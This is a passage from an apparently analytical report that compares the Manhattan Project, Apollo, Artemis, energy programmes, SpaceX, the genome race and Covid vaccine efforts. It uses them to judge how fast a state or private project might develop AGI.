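- Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through a porous barrier again and again, and the lighter atoms get through slightly more easily.
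- Electromagnetic separation fires charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more.
- A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards.
- A reactor, then called a pile, turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can separate because it is a different element.

The advisers could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production at once.

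A simple calculation shows why this saves time. Suppose that each route takes two and a half years to build and has a 50 percent chance of working. A government that tries them one after another will need two attempts on average, which takes five years and costs two plants. If it builds n at the same time, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for each route. With four routes and p = 0.5, that is about 94 percent after two and a half years. The government pays for four plants instead of an average of two, and will probably finish in half the time.

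This assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, but they do so only partly. All of them needed uranium ore, and all were useless without a working bomb design. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that reactor-made plutonium would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb it had planned, so it had to concentrate on a much harder design that squeezed the plutonium with explosives. If Hanford had been the only source of material, the whole project would have depended on that redesign.

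The routes that looked best early on did not deliver soonest. The centrifuge received much of the early money for uranium separation, but the test models kept shaking apart and the project dropped it in November 1942. The MAUD report had favoured gaseous diffusion and dismissed the alternatives, including plutonium. Yet by November 1942 the diffusion team at Columbia University had not produced any uranium-235, and the plant eventually cost $512 million, more than any other. The Uranium Committee decided in 1940 that another method, thermal diffusion, wasn't worth pursuing. Groves built a plant for it anyway in 1944, for about $16 million, and fed its slightly enriched uranium into the other separation plants. Bush's advisers had considered relying entirely on the electromagnetic method before the chemist James Conant talked them out of it. Anyone who chose a single route in 1941 might not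 have had a bomb by 1945. If AI companies merged and used all their chips for one design, they would lose the protection of pursuing several at once.

Groves also saved time by overlapping stages of work that engineers normally do in order. He skipped pilot plants for the three surviving routes and fixed the factory designs before the research was finished. As a result, the plants shut down repeatedly and needed a great deal of troubleshooting when they started up. Overlap can also lose time, since a factory built on a wrong guess may need rebuilding, but in this case the guesses were good enough.

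### Apollo

Apollo had a quicker start. The Soviet Union put the first human in space on 12 April 1961, and President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing on 25 May. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA had been studying a crewed landing since 1959, so it could answer quickly when Kennedy asked what the United States could win.

Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing was the end of the 1960s, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, about five months early. NASA's planners had been thinking of 1967, but the agency's leaders asked the White House for a looser public commitment. NASA needed the extra time, partly because a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967 and the agency flew no crews for about the next twenty months. The landing met the public deadline but came about two years after the internal target.

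The Planetary Society puts Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. The Congressional Research Service gives $19.4 billion, close to the direct project costs alone. By the usual account, NASA's administrator, James Webb, padded his engineers' estimates and told the government to expect about $20 billion. If so, Apollo overran by at most about 30 percent, far less than the atomic bomb project did.

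The timing of the money mattered as well as the amount. Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. Funding grew tenfold in the first few years, to a peak of about $42 billion a year in 2025 dollars (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). NASA's own staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964. NASA also sent 21 robotic missions to the Moon in seven years, because some scientists worried that a lander would sink into the surface. Early money let NASA find the hardest problems while there was still time to solve them. The Planetary Society adds that few NASA programmes since then have had this advantage, and that most of them missed their original schedules.

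### Artemis

NASA's current lunar programme, Artemis, is the closest parallel to Apollo, but it lacks Apollo's urgency. It began with a presidential directive in December 2017. Dreier expects it to cost about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo up to the same point, both in 2025 dollars. Spending has averaged only about $6 billion a year so far and would have to rise considerably to reach that total. For most of its history, the programme received about the same amount each year, regardless of its engineering problems. NASA has also lost staff, including about a fifth of its workforce in 2025.

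The date of NASA's first Artemis Moon landing has slipped repeatedly. IFLScience's *Artemis III has already been pushed back to late 2027* lists targets of 2024, 2025, 2026 and then mid-2027. Chandra's *Artemis Rewritten* (2026) explains that NASA changed the plan in early 2026, so that Artemis III will now test the crew capsule with one or both of the commercial landers in Earth orbit, and the first landing moves to Artemis IV.

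NASA said at a briefing on 23 October 2026 that it still aims to land on the Moon in 2028, according to *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026). It won't choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers until tests show which is better. *NASA Reveals New Timeline For Artemis Moon Base Missions* (News Radio 1470, 2026) gives early 2028 for Artemis IV. That looks optimistic, because internal SpaceX documents leaked in November 2025 put its lander's first Moon landing no earlier than September 2028, according to IFLScience. Blue Origin might be ready sooner, but a landing in 2029 or later would not be surprising.

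Even a landing in early 2028 would come about ten years after the directive, two years longer than Apollo took, although Artemis has had Apollo to learn from. Apollo's extra $185 billion may not fully explain its faster landing, because the programmes differ in other ways. NASA accepts less risk to its crews than it did in the 1960s and wants a permanent base as well as a landing. Artemis also started with hardware that Apollo lacked, since its crew capsule was already in development under Constellation, an earlier lunar programme that President Obama moved to cancel in 2010.

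The 2024 target for the Artemis Moon landing was never very realistic. NASA had planned to land in 2028 until March 2019, when the White House moved the date up four years without securing anything like Apollo's budget. An earlier deadline only speeds up a project if the money and staff come with it. Artemis may be roughly on time by NASA's original plan.

Changes of plan have also been expensive. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026) describes a review by NASA's inspector general of equipment that the agency no longer wants. NASA was on track to pay nearly half a billion dollars for one adapter between two parts of a rocket. The bomb project wasted money too, for example on heavy-water plants that it barely used, but it built those as insurance against delay in case graphite failed in the reactors. Much of the Artemis hardware, by contrast,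 was behind schedule when NASA cancelled it.

### Energy research after 1973

The energy programmes were well funded but have a poor reputation. After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress reorganised federal energy research twice in four years, first into a new research agency and then, in 1977, into a Department of Energy that combined it with about fifty other offices and programmes. From 1975 to 1980 the government spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy technology, in 2008 dollars. This matched Apollo's annual average and was well above the Manhattan Project's $4 billion, although it was a smaller share of the economy. By 2008 total spending had reached $118 billion, more than Apollo's $98 billion on the same basis.

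The best-known failure is the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to help companies make oil and gas substitutes from coal and shale by backing large plants that industry considered too risky. The law set a national target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and made about $20 billion available at first. The corporation closed in 1986 with only a few projects under way and most of the money unspent. The Congressional Research Service attributes the failure to lower energy prices, environmental problems, lack of support from the Reagan administration and administrative difficulties.

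The fall in energy prices would probably have been enough by itself to make the synthetic fuel program fail. Synthetic fuel made sense only if oil stayed expensive, and by 1986 oil had become much cheaper, so even a plant that worked as designed might have had no customers. The atomic bomb and the Moon landing didn't face this risk, because the government wanted them at almost any price.

### Four criteria for comparing the projects

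The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and energy research by their funding, the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal and the customer for the technology.

The energy programmes received a lot of money, so funding explains less than one might expect. The threat differed more. The energy crisis was an economic threat that rose and fell with the price of oil, even though President Carter called it the "moral equivalent of war", and research budgets fell along with the oil price through the 1980s. The energy programmes also had to satisfy private buyers and pursue aims that could conflict. For instance, a coal-based fuel that reduced oil imports could make pollution worse.

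These criteria seem sensible, but they come from three cases whose outcomes were already known. Two other projects give a partial check. The Superconducting Super Collider had a well-defined goal and a government customer, but after the Cold War it had no threat to justify it, and Congress cancelled it when its cost rose. Artemis also has a clear goal and a government customer, and it has a rival. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, has warned that China plans to land a crew on the Moon within three years. Yet Artemis's budget is nothing like Apollo's, so a rival alone is evidently not enough to make a government spend that much. This is probably some reason to doubt that fear of China will produce a well-funded AI project.

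The Soviet Union failed to land people on the Moon, although its government had an obvious rival, a clear goal and no private customers to please, all of which may improve a state project's chances. It did not approve a landing until 1964, spent less on it than the United States spent on its own, and let rival design bureaus compete for resources. Its N1 rocket failed on all four test flights, and the government abandoned the effort in the mid-1970s.

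### Why the famous successes mislead

Costs in the table are in dollars of the time unless otherwise noted. The energy research programme has no completion date because it had no single end point.

| Project | Go decision | Planned date | Actual date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | December 1942 | First half of 1945 | July 1945 | About $2 billion; forecast $400 million |
| Apollo | May 1961 | End of 1969 | July 1969 | $25.8 billion |
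| Energy research | 1974 | None overall | None | $118 billion by 2008 (2008 dollars) |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | June 1980 | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 | Closed in 1986, far short | About $20 billion available at first, mostly unspent |
| Superconducting Super Collider | January 1987 | Late 1990s | Cancelled in 1993 | About $2 billion spent; forecast had reached $12 billion |
| Constellation | January 2004 | Moon landing by 2020 | Cancelled in 2010 | About $9 billion |
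| Artemis | December 2017 | 2024, set in 2019 | Not before 2028 | About $105 billion by first landing (2025 dollars) |

Two of the seven projects reached their goal at about the planned time. The seven were not chosen at random, so two in seven is not a reliable base rate (the share of comparable past cases in which something happened). The atomic bomb and Apollo are included because they succeeded, and several of the others because they are well-known failures. Many lesser-known state projects, including some that finished on time, are missing.

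Still, looking only at successes is worse, and people usually do this when they call for a new Manhattan Project. Wellerstein points out that hardly anyone uses the "War on Cancer" as a model, because cancer still kills so many people, even though doctors can now treat many more cancers. Leaving out such cases distorts estimates of speed. For example, if 30 percent of projects of some type finish in three years and the rest take more than ten, someone who studied only the quick successes would conclude that such projects take three years, when the typical one takes more than ten.

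A fairer method is to fix the goal and the period, then count everyone who tried. Gosling mentions six countries that worked on fission around the time of the Second World War: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Only the United States had a bomb by the end of the war. One success in six is a much less impressive record for states than the American bomb alone, built in under three years. The German occupation stopped the French work, Britain lacked the resources for a full programme and joined the American one, Germany never settled on a coherent strategy, Japan ran short of materials, and the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949.

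Most of the six never made a full-scale attempt, so they provide little evidence of how fast a committed government can go. The American bomb is a relevant case for forecasting how fast a government will move once it has committed enormous resources and has a workable plan. But if the question is whether a government that takes an interest in a technology will get it quickly, the other five also belong in the reference class (the set of past cases similar enough to inform the forecast), because failure to commit is one of the main reasons state projects are slow.

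### Does AI have a clear goal and a settled method?

By the spring of 1942, Gosling writes, the bomb project had "a clear goal, plenty of money, but too little time". The method was still uncertain. When Groves ordered full-scale plants, nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, and theorists had just doubled their estimate of how much material a bomb would need. A year earlier, Compton's panel had put the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a runaway reaction, between 2 and 100 kilograms.

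But the planners could work out how spending would lead to a bomb. They knew what substance they needed and roughly how much. They could measure each process's yield in the laboratory and use it to estimate how many machines to build. Every step was uncertain, but they could test most steps before the bomb was finished and correct their plans.

AI developers can work towards a given level of prediction error in a model, but nobody knows what level, if any, would produce AGI. AI therefore has no known equivalent of the critical mass needed for a nuclear bomb.

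Apollo shows that a government can start a project before settling every detail. Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing more than a year before NASA decided how to do it. The options included launching one enormous rocket straight to the surface and assembling a ship in Earth orbit. In 1962, NASA chose to send a small lander down from a mothership circling the Moon. Its engineers could compare these options because they understood the physics and could calculate how much each ship would weigh. AI developers have no equally reliable way to compare two untested routes to AGI without building and testing part of each.

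The goal may be easier to define than the method. "Soviet dominance in space" was about as vague a threat as "losing the AI race", and Kennedy responded to it by setting a goal, a Moon landing, that anyone could check on television. A government could do the same by choosing a narrower target than AGI, such as AIR-10 or a system that finds and repairs flaws in all the software its armed forces use. This would make the project easier to manage and to time, but the result might be less useful than the government wanted. After six landings, NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that Apollo had accomplished its objectives and needed no more money, and no one has landed on the Moon since.

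In terms of method, AI in 2026 looks more like the bomb in the middle of 1941 than at the end of 1942. There is good evidence that the general approach works, but nobody has produced an equivalent of the MAUD report, with an estimate of how much is enough. Unlike the bomb's builders, AI companies have begun large-scale construction without one. A forecaster who wants to use the bomb's pace should probably count from July 1941, when Bush read the British draft. That gives four years to the first test instead of two years and seven months, assuming someone is about to write AI's equivalent of the report.

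## What happened when public and private teams pursued the same goal

No company tried to build an atomic bomb in the 1940s or to land people on the Moon in the 1960s, so neither project is evidence of whether a company would have been faster. Public and private teams did pursue some of the same goals later. NASA and SpaceX have developed rockets over the same years, a public consortium and a company both sequenced the human genome, and several vaccine makers took government development money in 2020 while one of the fastest turned it down. These comparisons are imperfect because every private team had some mixture of public money, public knowledge and a government customer.

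### Falcon 9 and NASA's cost model

In August 2006 NASA agreed to help SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded four years earlier, develop a rocket called Falcon 9 and a cargo capsule called Dragon. NASA would pay fixed sums as SpaceX reached agreed milestones, and SpaceX would own the results. NASA later used its standard cost model to estimate what the rocket would have cost under other arrangements. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* gives the estimates as $4.0 billion under NASA's traditional approach and $1.7 billion under a more commercial one. NASA verified that SpaceX had spent about $390 million, including $90 million on a smaller rocket, Falcon 1. These figures are the source of the popular claim that SpaceX built the rocket for a tenth of what the government would have paid.

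The model is a set of equations fitted to past projects. A simplified version for one part of a rocket would be

cost = a × Wᵇ × M

where W is the part's weight, a and b come from the cost of similar parts on earlier missions, and M adjusts for the technology and the style of management. According to McAfee, Culver and Naderi (2011), in *NASA Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM)*, the database held 149 NASA and Air Force missions and no commercial ones. A "commercial" estimate therefore comes from changing the settings, since the model has no record of what commercial rockets cost. The model also builds in the usual amount of trouble. When NASA used it to price an earlier exploration plan, it noted that the results assumed historical levels of changed requirements, budget shortfalls and schedule slips.

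NASA revised its $4.0 billion estimate after its staff visited SpaceX and found that they had described the rocket wrongly. For example, they had counted some structural weight as electronics and had underestimated how much hardware came from Falcon 1 or off the shelf. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives revised estimates of $1,383 million under a cost-plus contract and $443 million under a fixed-price one. The cost-plus estimate had fallen by about two-thirds, even though it now covered two test rockets instead of one.

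Even the revised figures are not directly comparable. The cost-plus estimate includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and contingencies, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Without them, the cost-plus estimate is about $900 million, roughly twice the fixed-price estimate of $443 million. Much of the remaining difference comes from the analysts' inputs to the model. They assumed that the fixed-price project had no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management, and that the cost-plus project had the opposite. The fixed-price estimate was within 13 percent of what SpaceX's agreement with NASA cost, according to McAfee and colleagues, but this is less impressive because NASA already knew the actual cost.

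NASA first said it was difficult to determine exactly why the actual cost was so much lower than predicted, then said in August 2011 that it had not analysed the difference in detail. SpaceX attributed the lower cost to having a small workforce, few layers of management and little infrastructure, and to making most things itself. It estimated that each dollar of work it outsourced cost between $3 and $5 once subcontractors had added overhead and profit. This explanation is plausible, but SpaceX was describing its own strengths.

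NASA produced these estimates without reference to a schedule, so they don't measure speed. Falcon 9 first flew in June 2010, less than four years after SpaceX's agreement with NASA, and Dragon reached the space station in May 2012. Ares I, the rocket NASA was developing for its Constellation programme in the same period, made one short test flight with a dummy upper stage before the government cancelled it. But Dragon arrived more than two and a half years later than the original agreement had planned, and SpaceX had needed six years and four attempts to get its first rocket, Falcon 1, into orbit.

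### Ansar and Flyvbjerg's comparison of 203 missions

A single rocket could be an exception, but Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, compared 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 with 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021. They measured speed as the time from the final investment decision or contract signing to the first successful launch, which is close to timing from the go decision. Some missions lacked data for some measures.

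| Measure | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from decision to launch | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |
| Average schedule overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| Missions that ran late | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Average cost overrun | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Missions that went over budget | 9 in 10 | 5 in 10 |

SpaceX was about 1.7 times as fast as NASA, a difference far too large to be chance. Ansar and Flyvbjerg found no significant difference in schedule overruns, but with only 15 SpaceX missions they could easily have missed one. In their summary, SpaceX promises delivery in three years and takes four, while NASA promises about four and takes six or seven. Forecasters should therefore add a good deal of time to dates given by either organization.

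The cost comparison is weaker than it looks because NASA's overruns are measured against its own estimate when it decided to go ahead, and SpaceX's against the price it bid. Under a fixed-price contract, the customer pays almost the same amount whatever the company spends, so a small measured overrun is almost guaranteed. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge the problem and argue that SpaceX could not have underpriced its work tenfold and stayed solvent. That seems right, but SpaceX could still have often spent 30 or 50 percent more than it expected and absorbed the loss.

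A bigger concern is that the missions may not have been alike. Ansar and Flyvbjerg say that they shared many features, such as getting a payload into space under the same laws of physics. However, NASA's missions include spacecraft such as Mars Observer, a probe with eight scientific instruments that took 17 years to plan and develop and lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. Buying a ride on a rocket already in production is easier than designing a new probe. SpaceX's times have fallen towards two years as Falcon 9's design has settled, which suggests that a good part of its advantage comes from repetition.

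Ansar and Flyvbjerg would probably agree, since they insist that their result is not about private success and public failure. They attribute it to NASA building one-off projects while SpaceX built a "platform", a basic design that it could repeat, test and improve in small steps. A government could in principle work this way too. They note that NASA tried in the 1990s, under the slogan "Faster, Better, Cheaper", and returned to its earlier approach after two failures. A public agency may find it harder to tolerate repeated small failures than a company like SpaceX, which has had many.

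The same source has a closer match in NASA's Artemis rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Both projects began around 2011 and reused existing hardware, SLS from the Space Shuttle and Falcon Heavy from Falcon 9. Falcon Heavy flew in February 2018 and SLS in November 2022, so the company was again roughly 1.7 times as fast. The cost gap was much larger, with Falcon Heavy costing at least $500 million and SLS more than $21 billion by 2021. Part of the gap reflects extra work, because SLS is more powerful and has to be safe enough for astronauts. SpaceX had first promised Falcon Heavy for 2013, and Congress had wanted SLS by the end of 2016, so Falcon Heavy was about five years late and SLS about six.

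### NASA's share in SpaceX's success

By Zapata's figures, taxpayers covered nearly half the cost of developing Falcon 9 and the cargo Dragon, with NASA contributing $396 million and SpaceX $454 million. In December 2008, when SpaceX was almost out of money, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights, without which Falcon 9 might not exist.

SpaceX also started from knowledge that NASA had paid for decades earlier. Its Merlin engine uses the same type of fuel injector as the engine that lowered Apollo's lander to the Moon. Dragon's heat shield is made from a version of a material that a NASA laboratory developed for space probes. By 2002 nobody doubted that a rocket could reach orbit, and SpaceX could hire people who had built one. The four years it spent on Falcon 9 are therefore a poor guide to how long a company would take to do something nobody has done before.

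The choice of examples also affects the comparison. NASA originally chose two partners for the cargo programme, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, and Kistler never got past the early funding. Studies of commercial spaceflight concentrate on SpaceX, just as calls for a new Manhattan Project concentrate on the bomb. A fairer average of how companies performed would include Kistler.

NASA was also the main customer for these systems. Zapata, in *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements*, finds that only two of the rockets and capsules NASA had bought on commercial terms, Falcon 9 and the Atlas rocket, had attracted customers outside government. Most of the others were therefore commercial mainly in the terms of their contracts. NASA did give up close control. It spent about 5 percent of the cargo programme's budget on managing it, compared with a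 usual figure of around 13 percent.

### Crew Dragon and Starliner

If a fixed-price contract made SpaceX fast, the same kind of contract should have made another company fast too. NASA came close to testing this in 2014, when it gave fixed-price contracts for carrying astronauts to the space station to both Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for $2.6 billion. Boeing had decades of experience in human spaceflight, and most people expected it to finish first.

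SpaceX flew its first astronauts in May 2020, about five years and eight months after the award and some three years late. A June 2026 summary by NASA's inspector general, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, counts 12 crewed missions since SpaceX's certification. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, carried two astronauts in June 2024, but several thrusters failed and helium leaked, so NASA brought the capsule home empty. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX Dragon the following March. NASA now plans to fly Starliner with only cargo before it carries astronauts again, and *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives the date of the cargo flight as January 2027. *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that astronauts will not fly on it until 2028, about 14 years after the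 award.

Boeing will have taken nearly two and a half times as long as SpaceX to start regular service, with more money and the same type of contract. That gap is larger than the average gap between NASA and SpaceX. It fits the argument that a project's pace depends heavily on the quality of the team, and that having several teams protects the customer. If NASA had chosen only one company in 2014, it might well have chosen Boeing, in which case it would still be buying seats from Russia.

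NASA's auditors found that the agency was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's experience, accepted unrealistic schedules and didn't use its rights to see data from Boeing's flight simulator. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware, and the agency's wish to keep two competing providers affected how it judged the risks. That wish gave it a reason to overlook Boeing's poor performance.

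SpaceX had its own head start because its cargo Dragon had been flying to the space station since 2012. The crew version was a second model, whereas Boeing was making a new capsule. NASA also slowed both companies down. According to an earlier audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency aimed to review each safety report within eight weeks, but the contractors said reviews could take six months.

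NASA is buying Orion, its deep-space capsule, under traditional contracts, which allows a rough comparison with the commercial capsules. Lockheed Martin won the main Orion contract in 2006, but Orion had still not carried a crew when Crew Dragon did in 2020. In *NASA's Commercial Crew Program is a Fantastic Deal*, Dreier (2020) put NASA's share of the development cost, adjusted for inflation, at $23.7 billion for Orion, $2.8 billion for Starliner and $1.7 billion for Crew Dragon. Dreier cautions that the comparison is limited because Orion has to keep people alive for weeks far from Earth, while the other two carry crews to and from orbit.

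### What the type of contract changes

A company on a cost-plus contract earns the same fee however much it spends, while on a fixed-price contract every extra dollar it spends reduces its profit. A fixed price therefore gives it a stronger reason to save money, but a much weaker reason to save time. A job that needs 2,000 engineer-years costs about the same with 1,000 engineers for two years as with 400 for five, and a company with better uses for its engineers may prefer the slower plan. Being paid later gives it some reason to hurry, but a rival, a penalty or other waiting customers give it a stronger one.

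NASA's recent contracts show a similar pattern. The agency is buying Moon landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin at fixed prices, and David reports in *Moon lander providers new NASA Office of Inspector General report flags issues* that the contracts have grown by only 6 percent and less than 1 percent. Even so, both landers are behind schedule. By contrast, a launch tower for later versions of SLS, which NASA ordered from the engineering company Bechtel on cost-plus terms in 2019, went far over budget and also fell behind schedule. NASA Watch reports in *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes* that the contract grew from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion. The tower was due in March 2023, and NASA told Bechtel to stop work on it in February 2026.

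Fixed-price contracts fail in a different way, when the supplier gives up. Collins Aerospace left a contract for new spacesuits in 2024 after NASA had paid it $37 million, and Ex Terra JSC's *NASA OIG* notes that the agency got some design data but no hardware. Only one supplier remained. The Space Review's opinion article *Reassessing NASA procurement strategy* counts one success among six small robotic Moon missions bought at fixed prices, with two partial failures, one complete failure and two cancellations. It argues that fixed prices suit repeat purchases but work badly for things that haven't been built before, because nobody can say what they will cost.

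A fixed price may still rise when a government depends on the supplier. In 2016 NASA agreed to pay Boeing an extra $287.2 million, partly to avoid a gap between Starliner flights. Auditors later called the payment unnecessary, according to ClickOrlando's *Report highlights NASA spending management problems within commercial crew program* (2019). NASA made no such offer to SpaceX, which was also late. NASA disagreed with the auditors, according to Design Development Today's *NASA faces significant safety technical challenges*.

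A government that wanted AGI quickly would probably have to accept cost-plus terms. No sensible company would quote a fixed price for something that nobody knows how to build, just as DuPont would not have quoted one for plutonium. DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and it was fast because of the war and because Groves supervised it closely. Companies developing AI for the market have neither kind of contract. They lose customers when they are late, which is a stronger incentive to hurry than any that NASA has written into a contract.

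### The human genome

The contest to sequence human DNA is the closest example of a race between a public and a private team. The Human Genome Project formally began in October 1990. American government agencies led it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, later made a large contribution. The project aimed to read all of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA within 15 years, at an expected cost of $3 billion. In May 1998, when it had finished only a few percent of the sequence, the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that planned to do the same work in three years for about $300 million.

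The public laboratories split the genome into large overlapping pieces, mapped where each piece belonged, and then sequenced the pieces one at a time. Celera broke the whole genome into tens of millions of small fragments, read them in any order, and used computers to fit them together. This method skipped the slow mapping stage, but many scientists doubted that it would work on human DNA, which is full of near-identical repeats.

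The Human Genome Project and Celera officially finished the first stage together. President Clinton announced both drafts at the White House in June 2000, and both teams published in February 2001. Celera had done its own sequencing in about nine months. The public project went on to produce a much more accurate version in April 2003. Celera never did, because it had by then turned to developing drugs. Other researchers filled the last gaps, about 8 percent of the genome, in 2022. Whether Celera won depends on whether the goal was a draft, which it reached a little faster, or a finished genome, which it didn't attempt.

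Celera also had help. The public laboratories put their data online every day, and Celera downloaded it. Celera's own fragments covered each letter 5.1 times on average, and the public data brought this to about 8. If fragments fall at random, the share of the genome that none of them covers is

e^(−c)

where c is the average coverage. At 5.1 that leaves about 0.6 percent unread, or 18 million letters, and at 8 it leaves about 0.03 percent, or one million. The public data didn't fall at random, so the real benefit was different, but it was clearly worth having. Leaders of the public project argued in 2002 that Celera's assembly had depended on theirs. Celera's scientists denied it, and in 2004 they published an assembly made from the company's own fragments alone, which showed that the method worked. Even so, the public data had let Celera stop sequencing earlier than it had planned.

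The headline costs, $300 million for the private team and nearly $3 billion for the public one, are misleading, as is the $4.0 billion figure for the rocket. The public figure covers 13 years of work, including maps, better machines, the genomes of other species and research on ethics. The American institute that led the project later estimated that the draft alone cost about $300 million worldwide. On that basis, the two teams spent similar amounts on similar products.

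Competition from Celera seems to have brought the public project's finish forward by about a year. Within months of Venter's announcement in May 1998, the project's managers moved their completion date from 2005 to 2003, and in 1999 they promised a draft by the spring of 2000. The Wellcome Trust sharply increased its funding days after the announcement. The original plan had about 88 months left to run in May 1998, and the project took 59, so it went at most 1.5 times as fast as planned. Celera can't be credited with the full two years, because much faster sequencing machines came on the market in 1998 and would have sped up the work anyway. Celera's sister company sold them to both sides. But the public scientists already knew how to go faster. Two of the project's leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had proposed a quicker plan in the mid-1990s, which their funders did not fully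 adopt, and it took a competitor to get them the permission and the money.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The American government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. It chose six main candidates, two for each of three technologies, so that the programme could continue if one technology failed. It paid for large trials, bought doses in advance, gave suppliers priority for scarce materials, and paid for factories to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Spending reached well over $10 billion by the end of 2020. The companies designed the vaccines and did most of the work.

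Paying for early production is what saved the most time, and a small calculation shows why companies might not do it unaided. Suppose that a production line costs K, that the vaccine has a probability p of working, and that starting early gets it to market t months sooner, with a profit of v a month. Starting early is worthwhile for the company if

p × v × t > (1 − p) × K

A company that builds a $500 million vaccine production line before knowing whether the vaccine works wastes that money only if the vaccine fails. If building early saves six months and the vaccine has a 50 percent chance of success, the company breaks even when it expects about $83 million in profit for each month saved. At a 20 percent chance, it needs $333 million a month. A big company with a promising vaccine might take that risk alone in a pandemic. A small company, or one whose vaccine was unlikely to work, would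 not, even though each month was worth vastly more to the country than the company's profit.

Pfizer took the financial risk of refusing Warp Speed's development money. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to keep its scientists free of bureaucracy. Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, took nearly $1 billion for development and worked with government scientists from the start. Both companies began their final trials on 27 July 2020. American regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December, so the two finished almost together after 11 months of work.

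The government money still made a difference. Pfizer could afford to lose $2 billion, but Moderna almost certainly could not have run a trial with 30,000 volunteers by itself. Pfizer also benefited from public support. Its German partner, BioNTech, which had designed the vaccine, received up to €375 million from the German government. In July, the United States promised to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine worked. The vaccine also used a technique from publicly funded research to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. Pfizer ran short of raw materials later in the year, and in December it got government help with supplies as part of a second order. This is some evidence that priority powers over suppliers are useful even to a rich company.

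Money didn't guarantee speed either. Among Warp Speed's other candidates, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine got American authorisation in February 2021 and Novavax's only in July 2022. The vaccines from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi and GSK never got it, although other countries used them. Warp Speed also fell far short of its target, with about 64 million doses released by the end of January 2021. It worked because it had backed several teams and needed only one or two of them to succeed.

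Sinopharm, a Chinese state company, was only three weeks behind. China approved its vaccine on 31 December 2020 and had been giving it to some workers since the summer. The vaccine used killed virus, an older and simpler method, and was less effective. People who cite the pandemic as proof that companies are faster tend to leave Sinopharm out.

### Which of these conditions AI companies have

Company-led teams usually produced a first working version sooner than government-led teams. In the comparisons that allow a figure, they were up to about 1.7 times as fast, but most of those comparisons make the companies look faster than they were. The conditions the company-led teams worked under may apply to AI development better than that figure does.

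| Condition | Where it helped | Commercial AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival close behind | Genome, vaccines | Yes, with at least three leading companies |
| A design to repeat and improve | Falcon 9, Dragon | Yes, each model builds on earlier ones |
| A result that anyone can check | All | In part, for software and mathematics more than for AGI |
| A customer committed in advance | Cargo flights, vaccines | No single one, but many paying customers |
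| Earlier public work to build on | All | Some, but companies now hold much of the newest knowledge |

AI companies meet the first two conditions to an unusual degree. Each new model reuses data, code and methods from the last one, which makes the companies much more like Ansar and Flyvbjerg's platforms than NASA's one-off probes. They also have rivals who can overtake them within months, which NASA's contractors mostly lacked. Merging the companies into one state project would remove those rivals. The project could still work in small steps, although NASA's experience suggests that officials would be tempted to plan one very large training run and wait for it.

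SpaceX and Celera were latecomers, as the last row of the table shows, which makes it harder to use these cases as evidence in favour of companies. They started after public programmes had shown that the goal was possible, trained many of the people and published much of the knowledge. They could choose a faster route because others had already found a slower one. In AI the companies went first, so a government that took over now would be the latecomer and could learn from several companies' mistakes. But it could do so only if the people who had made those mistakes were willing to work for it, because the companies don't publish their results online every night as the Human Genome Project did.

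## Whether a government could buy more computing power than companies already do

A government that started late could overtake the AI companies if it gathered far more chips than any of them had. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had far more resources than any company of their time. But American companies now spend a larger share of GDP on data centres than the government spent on the bomb or the Moon landing. A state AI project would therefore need a budget several times Apollo's share of GDP just to match them.

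### Shares of GDP then and now

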